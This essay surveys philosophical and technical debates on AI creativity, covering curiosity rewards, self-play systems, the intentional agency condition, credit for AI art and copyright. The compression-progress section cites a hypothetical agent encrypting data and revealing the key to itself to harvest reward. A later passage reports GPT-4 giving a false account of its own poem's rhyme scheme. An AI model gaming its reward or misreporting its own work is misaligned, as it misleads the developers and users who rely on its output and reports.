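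The weaker kind of curiosity is fairly easy to find in today's AI agents. Brainard borrows a test from the philosopher Lani Watson, who says we should not generally call someone curious about a subject if they turn down free information about it. A coding agent that meets an unexplained error will look up the documentation, run a small experiment and read the result without being told to take those steps. Claude read OpenAI's related construction while working on the invariant subspace problem. Brainard's 2023 claim that a model will not pursue anything unless told to is no longer true of individual steps, but it is still generally true of whole tasks. An agent normally stops when it finishes a task and does not return the next day to something odd it noticed along the way.

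Brainard also quotes ChatGPT's statement that it had no preferences of its own. This is weak evidence, because developers train models to answer such questions in particular ways. The better evidence is what the models did, or failed to do, without prompting.

Brainard limits the argument to the models of 2023 and accepts that an artificial system might in principle do whatever a brain can, including be curious. Many animals seem curious without being especially intelligent, so Brainard is not surprised that models have become more capable without becoming curious.

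### Whether anything matters to a machine

De Jaegher sees a more basic obstacle, arguing in *Information and Data Will Never Deliver Creativity* that true creativity comes from things mattering. The Dutch musician Eric de Jong played a Baroque song on Belgian radio and then revealed that an AI had made it. He called the song a kind of average of all Baroque music and concluded that human musicians are more generic than they think. De Jaegher thinks he drew the wrong lesson, because Bach's music had mattered to him. In the same programme, he had described hearing Bach on the radio as a small child, and his mother taking him out that day to buy the record.

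De Jaegher works in the enactive approach to cognitive science, which studies minds as part of how living things keep themselves alive. An organism has to keep rebuilding itself from the world around it, so some things nourish it and others poison it. In De Jaegher's view, this is the most basic way in which anything can matter. An AI system has no life to sustain, so nothing matters to it.

Being alive cannot be enough for creativity, since a bacterium is alive and swims towards sugar but isn't creative. Whether being alive is necessary is less clear. De Jaegher gives the example of someone who decides to walk in the forest more often and suddenly finds hiking boots and bear spray relevant. The need to survive explains why the bear spray matters, but it doesn't explain the walks very well. Once someone has adopted an aim, it can make things relevant whether or not it helps them survive.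 An AI agent repairing a program also treats some files as relevant and ignores the rest.

De Jaegher could answer that nothing happens to the agent if it fails. That is true, and animals may well have begun to care about things because failure could kill them. But we would need another argument to show that only something that can die is able to care.

### Rewarding a machine for learning

Some researchers have tried to build curiosity instead of waiting for it to appear. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on this since 1990. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposes that an agent should do the following:

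1. Keep a record of everything it observes and does.
2. Look for regularities that allow it to store the record in fewer bits.
3. Receive a reward equal to the number of bits saved whenever it learns to store the record more briefly.
4. Use reinforcement learning to choose actions that will bring more of this reward.

The agent measures the size of the same record before and after learning. If the record took up 1,000 bits and now takes up 400, the reward is 600. Schmidhuber compares this with Newton's law of gravity, a short formula that saves us from describing the fall of every apple separately. On this theory, data is beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, and interesting if the description is still getting shorter. A song you have just heard ten times stops being interesting because you have nothing left to learn from it.

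Suppose an agent can watch three screens, each showing one black or white dot a second. The first repeats a fixed pattern of ten dots. The second shows dots at random, but nine in ten are black. The third shows black or white with equal probability. The agent's prediction error is measured by the number of bits it needs to record new dots. At first it has no idea what to expect, so it needs one bit per dot. The table gives approximate figures for the error that remains after the agent has learned what it can.

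| Screen | Bits saved on the first 1,000 dots | Prediction error on the next 1,000 dots |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating pattern | 970 | 0 |
| Random, nine in ten black | 530 | 470 |
| Random, half black | 0 | 1,000 |

An agent rewarded for saving bits will learn the pattern, then the proportion of black dots on the second screen, and then lose interest in both. It will never have much reason to watch the third. But if the agent is rewarded for prediction error, the third screen will remain the best one for as long as the agent watches.

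Schmidhuber's first system, from 1990, had this fault. It rewarded prediction errors in the hope that the agent would learn from them. The next year he changed the system to reward improvements in prediction, and added a second network that learned to forecast those improvements. Random signals made the first network's targets vary wildly but hardly changed the network in the long run, so the second network could learn to predict no progress from them.

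Prediction error is easier to calculate, however, and people continued to use it. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change channels, which brought up random pictures. Agents rewarded for prediction errors learned to find their way through the maze much more slowly when the television was there.

Kolmogorov complexity ranks a million coin tosses above any poem of the same length. Compression progress also corrects this, because coin tosses bring no reward. But it can still reward discoveries that have no value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, pointed out in 2011 that an agent rewarded for compression progress could encrypt worthless data and then reveal the key to itself. A million encrypted zeros look random, and a good key may be only 128 bits long, so learning the key would save nearly a million bits, which would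 be an enormous discovery by Schmidhuber's measure.

### Searching for what is new

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tried rewarding novelty directly. In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm developed neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The obvious method is to score each robot by how close it gets to the exit. But their hardest maze had dead ends near the exit, so robots that entered one scored well and the search got stuck. This method solved the maze in only three of 40 runs.

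Novelty search scored each robot by the average distance from where it finished to the nearest places where other robots had finished, regardless of where the exit was. It solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs.

The algorithm looked only for novelty, but the walls of the maze supplied a standard that the score left out, so its success is consistent with the earlier points about random recombination. A robot that steers badly hits the nearest wall, and there are only a few places where that can happen, so later robots had to steer better to finish anywhere else. When Lehman and Stanley opened up the outside of the maze, novelty search usually failed too, because robots could always finish somewhere new by wandering further away. They also chose what would count as new. If they had compared the exact movements of the wheels, a robot that twitched at random would have scored very well.

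*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), by Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines a system as open-ended if an observer finds the things it produces both novel and learnable. Suppose the observer has seen the first few items and tries to predict later ones. The items are novel if, for every later item T, some item after it is harder to predict. They are learnable if the observer gets better at predicting item T after seeing more of the items before it.

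The screen with equal numbers of black and white dots fails both parts of the definition. Later dots are no harder to predict than earlier ones, and watching more of them does not make them easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues think AlphaGo is open-ended for human players, who could not foresee its moves but learned from them. But the definition depends on the observer, so a system might be open-ended for an expert and produce only noise for a beginner. It also doesn't account for whether the items are any good, except through what the observer chooses to predict.

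### Systems that set their own exercises

Language models can now make up the problems they train on. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had a single model invent small programming tasks and try to solve them. In some tasks, the model is given a program and must either predict the output from an input or work out a possible input from an output. In others, it writes a program that fits several examples. A computer runs the code to check each answer. The only starting example Zhao and colleagues supplied was a program that returns its input.

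The model gets a reward for solving tasks and for proposing them. If it solves a proposed task in a fraction s of its attempts, the reward for proposing it is 1 − s, or nothing if it never succeeds, which favours tasks that the model can solve but rarely does. Proposing a task that it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and proposing one that it always solves earns nothing.

After this training, a model with seven billion weights scored about ten points higher, on average, on coding and mathematics tests. It slightly outperformed similar models trained on tens of thousands of human-written problems. The title is a slight exaggeration, because the model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

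*R-Zero*, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, followed later in 2025. It uses one copy of a model to write mathematical questions and another to answer them. The first copy earns the highest reward for a question when the second gives its most common answer about half the time. There is no code to run, so training treats that most common answer as correct. The models still improved, although the proportion of these answers that were right fell from about 79 to 63 per cent as the questions got harder.

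Both systems have to guard against a version of the noisy screen. A question about a coin toss would always be at the right level of difficulty, but nobody would learn anything from it. Zhao and colleagues accept only programs that give the same output every time. Questions in ordinary language that get different answers because they are vague are harder to exclude.

These systems choose their own problems, which Häggström's colleague might not expect, but they choose them for what the model will learn by solving them. Once the model has learned to solve a task, the answer has no further use. No reward in either system depends on whether an answer would matter to anything else. People, by contrast, care about the Riemann hypothesis because they want to know whether it is true and what follows from it.

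### Whose curiosity it is

Suppose researchers found a reward that did all this, and trained an agent that went around looking for deep questions. One could still object that the curiosity belonged to the people who built it in. But people do not choose to be curious either. In 1950 Harry Harlow and colleagues reported that rhesus monkeys would take a mechanical puzzle apart again and again without getting any food for it. Natural selection presumably gave us a similar tendency because ancestors who explored found useful things. Schmidhuber recommends building curiosity into machines for much the same reason, since an agent that rarely receives other rewards might take far too long to discover that exploring pays. (He sets aside the possibility that curiosity kills the cat.)

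An agent's motive can also differ from the reward that shaped it. Evolution explains why people wonder about prime numbers, but they don't do it to have more descendants. A reward for saving bits could similarly produce an agent that looks for patterns but has no aim that concerns bits. The reward would explain how the agent came to explore, but we would have to study its behaviour to learn what it was trying to achieve.

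Human curiosity does have a wider range than artificial curiosity. People can be curious about things their ancestors never encountered, and they have other wants, so they can decide that a fascinating question is not worth ten years of work. The model in *Absolute Zero* could be "curious" only about short programs whose output a computer could check, and it had no other interests to weigh against them. Developers could widen that range, and agents that work for days on varied tasks already have more to choose from.

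We would learn more by leaving such an agent alone with time and computing power but no task. We could see whether it returned to questions it had met earlier, passed over easy rewards to work on them, and sometimes dropped one because it had found a better one. A person who did those things would seem curious, whatever had made them that way.

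## Intention, agency and credit

Pearson and colleagues describe an "intentional agency condition", under which a maker is creative only if it acts on goals that it consciously represents and desires. Gaut, Livingston and Brainard all defend some version of this condition. Someone can accept it and still doubt that a creator must be curious.

The definition combines having a goal, intending and being conscious, which can occur separately. A heat-seeking missile has a goal, but few people think it wants anything. A person driving home along a familiar road may intend every turn without being conscious of any of them. Defenders of the condition also differ in how much they require. Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, say only that a creative thing must be "the non-accidental result of agency", and they count mental acts as well as physical ones. Their version does not mention consciousness,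 which is the hardest of the three to establish in a machine.

### Trees, oysters and sunsets

An oyster can make a pearl unlike any other, and people will pay a great deal for it, but nobody calls the oyster creative. Gaut's example is a tree that grows an elegant and distinctive canopy. The tree "is not acting at all", he writes, because it has no beliefs or desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds snowflakes, sunsets and the patterns that wind makes in desert sand. The argument from these cases runs like this:

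1. Trees, oysters and the weather produce things that are new and valuable.
2. None of these things is creative.
3. What they lack is an agent who meant to produce them.
4. So nothing is creative unless an agent meant to produce it.

The third step offers one explanation, but there are others. A tree also has no taste, no learned skill and no way of comparing one canopy with another. Anyone who thinks creativity requires skill or judgement can agree that the tree is not creative without mentioning intentions.

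To test whether creativity requires intention, we need a maker that lacks only intention. The snowboarder whose tracks happen to form a pleasing pattern comes closer than a tree, because the snowboarder is a skilful agent. But no judgement about the pattern shaped the tracks either, so the case fits equally well with the claim that the maker must intend the result and the claim that the maker's judgement must shape it.

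We would have to consider a maker that intends nothing but whose sense of what is good still shapes the result. Many people think an image generator is roughly like that. If they are right, agreeing about trees does not commit us to any view about image generators.

People who believe God made the sunset can call it creative without sounding odd. The encyclopedia takes this as support for the condition, since the word fits once there is an agent. But such a God presumably has skill and taste as well as intentions, so agency may not be the only reason the word fits.

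### Praise

Paul and Stokes have another argument, which starts from what people are doing when they call something creative:

1. To call something creative is to praise whoever made it.
2. Nobody deserves praise for something they are not responsible for.
3. Only an agent can be responsible for something, and only if it did not happen by accident.
4. So a creative thing must be the non-accidental result of agency.

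They think anyone who said "*Guernica* is creative, but no one is responsible for it" would have misunderstood the word "creative". The sentence does sound much worse than it would with "beautiful" in place of "creative". They also imagine a world whose inhabitants make things as lovely and useful as ours, but entirely by instinct, as easily as we breathe. They think this world would contain no creativity.

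The imaginary world lacks intention, but its inhabitants also never fail, hesitate or try another way, so a reader may deny that they are creative because they never explore anything.

Paul and Stokes also point out how people justify calling a work creative. Someone who calls Jackson Pollock's *White Light* creative will probably explain how he dripped and threw paint onto a canvas on the floor, using sticks and trowels, and how he broke with cubism and surrealism. This is a good argument for the process view but a weaker one for the agency condition, because a machine could also throw paint in a way nobody had tried. Only Pollock's wish to make the painting express his own gestures requires an intention. Paul and Stokes concede that none of their arguments is conclusive by itself.

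The argument from praise also depends on what we mean by praise. Praise can be approval, as when we praise a wine, or credit, as when we praise a winemaker, and only credit requires responsibility. Pearson and colleagues think that "creative" expresses approval, which usually takes the form of credit for a person but remains plain approval for a machine. Langland-Hassan thinks the word need not express praise at all. People naturally praise artists, and praising flukes makes no sense, which is enough to explain why "creative" usually sounds like a compliment to somebody.

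Defenders can answer that people use "creative", like "clever" but unlike "delicious", to judge how a thing was made as well as the thing itself. A teacher who learns that a pupil copied a poem will stop calling it creative, though the poem is as good as before. But the teacher has also learned that the poem isn't new, so the standard definition explains the change of mind equally well. A better test is a poem that its writer neither copied nor controlled. Coleridge claimed that "Kubla Khan" came to him in an opium-induced sleep, and readers who believe him don't usually think the poem less creative.

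### Songs that arrive in sleep

Many artists say their best work comes to them without deliberate thought. Paul McCartney says he woke up one morning with "Yesterday" in his head. Tom McClelland, a philosopher at Cambridge, told Thought Economics that such cases are one reason he thinks creativity does not require consciousness. Langland-Hassan quotes Neil Young on songwriting ("As soon as I start thinking, I quit") and Paul Simon, who consciously tries not to think about what a song should say.

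Defenders of the condition have a good answer to this. Young sits down to write songs, and his method is to stop when he starts to think. McCartney woke with a tune, but he then spent weeks asking people whether they recognised it, and longer finding words for it. An intention to write a song need not specify which song, and hardly could, since nobody can completely foresee a creative idea before having it.

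But an intention this loose excludes very little. Suppose a painter walks into the studio intending to make a beautiful picture, trips, and knocks over a pot of paint that happens to produce one. The painter got the intended result, yet this is no more creative than the same accident without the intention. Paul and Stokes can exclude the spill, but only because they require the result to be non-accidental. We still need a reason to think that only intentions can prevent a result from being an accident.

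### Horned dinosaurs and Velcro

People often call evolution creative, although biologists do not think it intends anything. Currie and Turner (2023) argue in *Creativity Without Agency* that the description is accurate. Their main example is the ceratopsids, the group of dinosaurs that includes *Triceratops*, which evolved a wide variety of horns and frills from one basic plan.

They find all three of Boden's kinds of creativity in evolution. A horse and a donkey combine to produce a mule. A population explores possible forms as mutation supplies variants and selection favours the fitter ones. The first many-celled organisms transformed what was possible, because they could grow beyond the physical limits on the size of a single cell and their cells could specialise in different tasks.

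Currie and Turner argue that if we dropped intention from the concept of creativity, we would lose very little besides the link with praise and blame. Their case does not rest on an intuition that evolution is creative. They also argue that a process is creative if its products deserve a certain kind of aesthetic attention. Sunsets also reward attention, so this second argument needs a way to exclude them. Currie and Turner suggest using an evolutionary counterpart of Gaut's flair to specify the kind of attention they mean.

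They contrast the dinosaurs with Velcro. Its inventor, a Swiss engineer called Georges de Mestral, got the idea in 1941 from burrs that had stuck to his dog and his trousers. About eight years later he had two pieces of cotton, one covered in tiny hooks and the other in tiny loops, that gripped each other in the same way. Under the intentional agency condition, de Mestral's adaptation of the hook was creative, but the hook's original evolution was not.

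A defender can accept this result and add that "creative evolution" is a figure of speech, like "cruel winter". One test is whether people withdraw the description when pressed. Anyone who calls the winter cruel will readily agree that it is not really cruel. Currie and Turner have considered the matter at length and still describe evolution as creative, but two philosophers defending a theory are not a representative sample of English speakers.

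### Goals without consciousness

Helliwell (2025), in *Creativity, Agency, and AI*, argues that creativity requires agency but not intentional action. The usual objection to creative machines is that agency means acting intentionally, which takes mental states that machines lack. Helliwell argues that a minimal, teleological kind of agency, in which the agent is directed towards a goal, would satisfy the reasons for including agency in an account of creativity. Unlike a sunset, AlphaGo is directed towards a goal, which is winning.

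The minimal account excludes sunsets and snowflakes, but perhaps not Gaut's tree, which turns its leaves towards the light. A thermostat also has a goal of a sort. This is not a serious problem if agency is only one of several conditions for creativity, since a thermostat never makes anything new and some further condition could exclude the tree. The argument from praise is harder for the minimal account to answer, because nobody holds a thermostat responsible for a cold room, even though it has a goal of a sort.

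McClelland's position is between these two. He thinks creativity requires "something like agency", because colliding tectonic plates make new mountains without being creative. He says the plates have no project and are not searching for new ways of doing something. Whether a language model is creative therefore depends on what kind of mind it has, but not on whether it is conscious. In a 2026 paper on artificial creativity and consciousness, which Pearson and colleagues discuss, he observes that supporters of machine creativity can simply declare that agency does not need consciousness, and opponents can just as easily declare that it does. He calls the result a "dialectical stalemate".

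It may help to treat agency as a matter of degree. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* assesses it along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct influence on the world, long-term planning, and acting for reasons. By these measures, a thermostat has very little agency, a chatbot writing a limerick has somewhat more, and an AI agent that plans and carries out a day's programming has much more than either.

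Philosophers still disagree about whether such an agent's plan is an intention. Daniel Dennett held that we may attribute beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour we can predict by doing so. Others reply that an intention is a mental state that causes an action, and that current AI has no mental states. Brainard concluded that the models of 2023 could not satisfy the agency condition. Similarly, *On the Creativity of AI Agents* argues that agents built from language models still lack key aspects of creativity as a process. It does find their output creative, though not at the highest level.

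A model's statements about its own intentions are poor evidence of whether it has any. When Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4 why it had written a poem as it did, it gave a detailed list of decisions that included choosing an ABAB rhyme scheme, but the poem rhymes AABB.

We could learn more by checking whether a plan controls what the agent does next. Suppose an agent outlines a detective story, and someone secretly changes the murderer in the outline before the agent writes the first chapter. If the agent then plants clues that point to the new murderer and removes a scene that would have given that character an alibi, the plan is doing much of what an intention does for a novelist. This experiment would not show whether the agent also wants the story to succeed.

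### The tuned guitar

A result can be neither accidental nor intended. Langland-Hassan gives the example of a guitar tuned to an open chord. Someone who strums it may mean only to make a noise, but the tuning explains the harmony. Langland-Hassan argues that genes and past experience tuned Neil Young much as training tunes a neural network, so good songs can come from Young's subconscious without being flukes, even though he did not intend them.

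One way to make the idea more exact is to ask what would happen if the details changed. The guitar strings still harmonise if someone strums a little harder or starts from the other side, though they may not if the tuning changes. With the spilled paint, a slightly different stumble would probably have ruined the picture, and nothing about the artist or the pot made a good picture likely.

Someone tuned the guitar on purpose, so a defender of the intentional agency condition could say that the harmony depends on the tuner's intention. But the example of Young shows that tuning doesn't require a tuner, because his genes and experiences tuned him to write good songs even though nobody arranged them for that purpose.

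The guitar example also shows a weakness in the account, since strumming the guitar again produces the same chord. Pearson and colleagues object that a system could likewise express its tuning repeatedly without making anything else new. They add that a single good result could still be a fluke, and that tuning does not explain why people care so much about intentions.

They therefore propose that creativity is an ability. A system has it if the way it is organised causes its new and valuable outputs and would enable it to produce more of them, in a goal-directed way and not at random. We usually can't inspect this organisation directly, so we have to infer it from signs such as these:

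- The system succeeds repeatedly.
- Its results are hard to predict, but not random.
- It announces what it is going to do and then does it, or can explain afterwards how and why it did it.
- Somebody designed it to produce such things.
- It adapts when it meets an obstacle.

No single sign of creativity is necessary. A black box that kept producing masterpieces would count as creative even if it could not communicate. Intentions matter because they are good evidence that a result was not luck. In some forms of pool, for example, players have to name the pocket before they shoot. Naming the pocket does not change how the ball rolls, but it makes luck a much less likely explanation if the ball goes in.

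### A random generator, a one-hit machine and a formulaic one

Suppose a random generator writes a good poem once in a million attempts, and an able machine does so once in two attempts. If we do not know which kind of machine we have and its first poem is good, that result is 500,000 times as probable from the able machine as from the random generator. Even a single success can therefore be strong evidence of ability.

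Suppose the machine's owner ran it a million times and shows us only the best poem. The random generator had about a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one good poem, and the able machine was practically certain to. We are then only about 1.6 times as likely to be shown a good poem if the machine is able, which is hardly any evidence of ability. Repeated success can mislead us in the same way, because the random generator would produce about a thousand good poems in a billion attempts. We therefore need to know how often a machine fails as well as how often it succeeds.

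Both accounts exclude the random generator once we know how it works. It has no tuning, because another draw of random numbers would almost certainly have produced a bad poem instead of the good one. It has no creative ability either, since nothing in it makes good poems more likely.

The one-hit machine paints a single good picture and then breaks down. Pearson and colleagues say that we would not call it creative, but on their own account this should depend on why it stopped. If the machine could have painted other good pictures had a wire not burned out, it had the ability. They say much the same about Emily Brontë, who published one novel and died a year later. She planned *Wuthering Heights* carefully and overcame many difficulties in writing it, so we can infer that she could have written another. A machine that had only one picture stored in its memory could not have painted a second,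 so it lacked the ability.

This suggests that their first objection to tuning is about evidence. A machine could be tuned even though one good picture may not be enough to show it.

The formulaic machine paints an attractive harbour at dusk, then a thousand more that differ only in the number of boats. It is certainly tuned, since its good results are no accident. The ability account excludes it because, after the first few pictures, nothing it makes is new in any important way. This seems right, and it is the ability account's clearest advantage over tuning. Many language models fall between the formulaic machine and an able one, as suggested by how often they compare time to a river.

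The ability account has problems too. Pearson and colleagues want to count evolution as creative, but they also say that a creative system must produce things in a goal-directed way, and evolution has no goals. They could drop that requirement and require only that a creative system make good results more likely, as selection does.

Others think ability is not enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gaut and James Grant hold that creativity is a disposition, which includes a tendency to use the ability when there is an opportunity. We would not call someone creative if they could write wonderful stories but never bothered to. The poet Arthur Rimbaud gave up poetry at 21, but he was still creative until then. A language model has the disposition in one sense, because it writes a story whenever someone asks for one. It lacks the motivation that Gaut also requires, unless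 responding reliably to requests counts as motivation.

### How people use the word

Pearson and colleagues think that a theory of creativity should broadly fit the way people talk, and that people increasingly call AI creative. They counted how often "creative AI", "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer" appeared in Google's collection of scanned books and in a large collection of online news. In the books, "creative AI" began to rise sharply in about 2017. They admit that some of the writers who used the phrase may have been denying that AI is creative, or just discussing whether it is.

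The evidence is weaker than that admission suggests. The phrase "creative AI" can mean AI for creative work rather than AI that is itself creative, just as "medical AI" means AI for use in medicine. The counts also stop at the end of 2022, about a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they provide very little evidence of how people talk now.

Pearson and colleagues also cite experts who call AI creative while denying that it has intentions. Most of these experts are philosophers who argue for that position, so their usage provides little independent evidence for it. Lee Sedol is a less partisan example. Helliwell quotes him as saying that he thought AlphaGo was merely a machine based on probability calculation until he saw move 37 and changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

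Defenders of the intentional agency condition may suspect that people who talk like this are imagining a mind in the machine. In a survey Caterina Moruzzi published in 2022, people judged artificial agents to have less agency and less creativity than human beings, and those who saw more agency also tended to see more creativity. This could be because people think creativity requires agency, or because admiring a machine's work leads them to credit it with agency. The survey cannot separate the two explanations. In another recent survey, most Americans did not believe AI to be conscious, which also does little to support the defenders' suspicion.

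Professional critics do not treat the question as settled either. In *Spectrum of creative agencies in AI-based art*, Loivaranta, Hautala and Lundman analysed 39 reviews of AI art from major newspapers to find out how critics discuss who or what the creative agent is, and how this affects their judgement of the work. The "spectrum" in the title refers to the range of answers about who or what that agent is.

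An experiment published by Ziv Epstein and colleagues in 2020 suggests how easily these attributions change. They described the making of an AI artwork to different people, sometimes presenting the AI as a tool and sometimes as an agent. The wording changed how human the AI seemed, and with it how people divided credit between the AI and the people involved. If a one-paragraph description can do this, everyday usage is probably too unstable to decide between theories of creativity.

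### Programmers, data authors and prompters

Perhaps the people who build and use a machine supply the intentions it lacks. Raphaël Millière has defended this view, on which the creativity we see in an AI picture belongs to those who wrote the program, chose the training data or typed the prompt. Stokes and Paul similarly expect readers to credit the programmers, and perhaps the users, with creativity.

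Pearson and colleagues reply that none of these people could accurately envision the result. Programmers are often surprised by what their systems produce. Prompters usually contribute very little, and some services use a language model to rewrite the prompt before the image generator receives it. Pearson and colleagues cite the philosopher Ted Nannicelli, whose 2025 article takes a "moderately skeptical" view of mass AI art. By their account, he holds that the prompting behind a typical AI picture does not amount to genuine creative agency. He also observes that people increasingly see the AI system, rather than its programmers or users, as the source of the creativity.

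Lack of foresight is a weak reason to deny anyone credit. A theatre director cannot foresee exactly what the actors will do, but still deserves some credit for the performance. A more useful question is how much of a result's merit depends on each person's choices.

By that standard, programmers deserve much credit for an image generator and very little for any particular picture. It is harder to decide how much credit is due to the people whose work is in the training data. One illustrator among millions has almost no influence on most pictures. But Stokes and Paul show images that users requested as paintings "by Greg Rutkowski", a living fantasy illustrator, including one of climate change killing humanity. Much of what is attractive about such a picture may come from Rutkowski, who had no intentions about it and probably did not know it existed. He has a claim to credit, but it cannot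 rest on derived intentions.

Prompters vary the most in how much they contribute. Langland-Hassan chose the topic of creativity and AI, asked GPT-4 to suggest a prompt for an interesting image about it, and copied that prompt into the image generator Midjourney. Other people write hundreds of prompts, throw away most of the results and repaint parts of the rest. Arielli's *On Vector Agency* describes a spectrum of control that runs from prompting through selecting and editing to adjusting the model itself, and argues that agency in generative AI has no single location.

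*Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (2025) compared 50 professional artists with laypeople of similar age and background. Both groups used the same image generator, first to copy a given picture as closely as possible and then to make something creative. On average, the artists did better at both tasks. This suggests that prompting takes skill and that a prompter's choices can affect the result, so it is reasonable to give credit for them. A language model that wrote prompts for the same tasks outscored the average artist on the creative one, so skill at prompting does not have to come from a person.

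Most people seem willing to give prompters some credit. In a study published in 2025, Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Elissa Redmiles held an AI art competition with 432 participants, some of whom made pictures while others judged them. Participants thought that making AI art took creativity and effort but not skill. They were most likely to name the prompters, and the artists whose work had trained the model, as the pictures' authors.

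The law gives less weight to prompting. The US Copyright Office will not register a work made by a machine or mechanical process that "operates randomly or automatically" without creative input from a human author. In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture and listed his program, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. It ruled that the Copyright Act requires a human author, citing, among other provisions, the one that measures the length of copyright by the author's lifetime. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The appeals court was interpreting a statute and did not decide whether machines are creative. It also did not decide how much a person must contribute, because Thaler had told the Office that the machine worked alone,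 and the court held that he argued too late that he was the author himself. In a January 2025 report, the Office took the view that prompts alone do not give users enough control over current systems to make the users authors, though they can hold copyright in whatever they add or arrange themselves.
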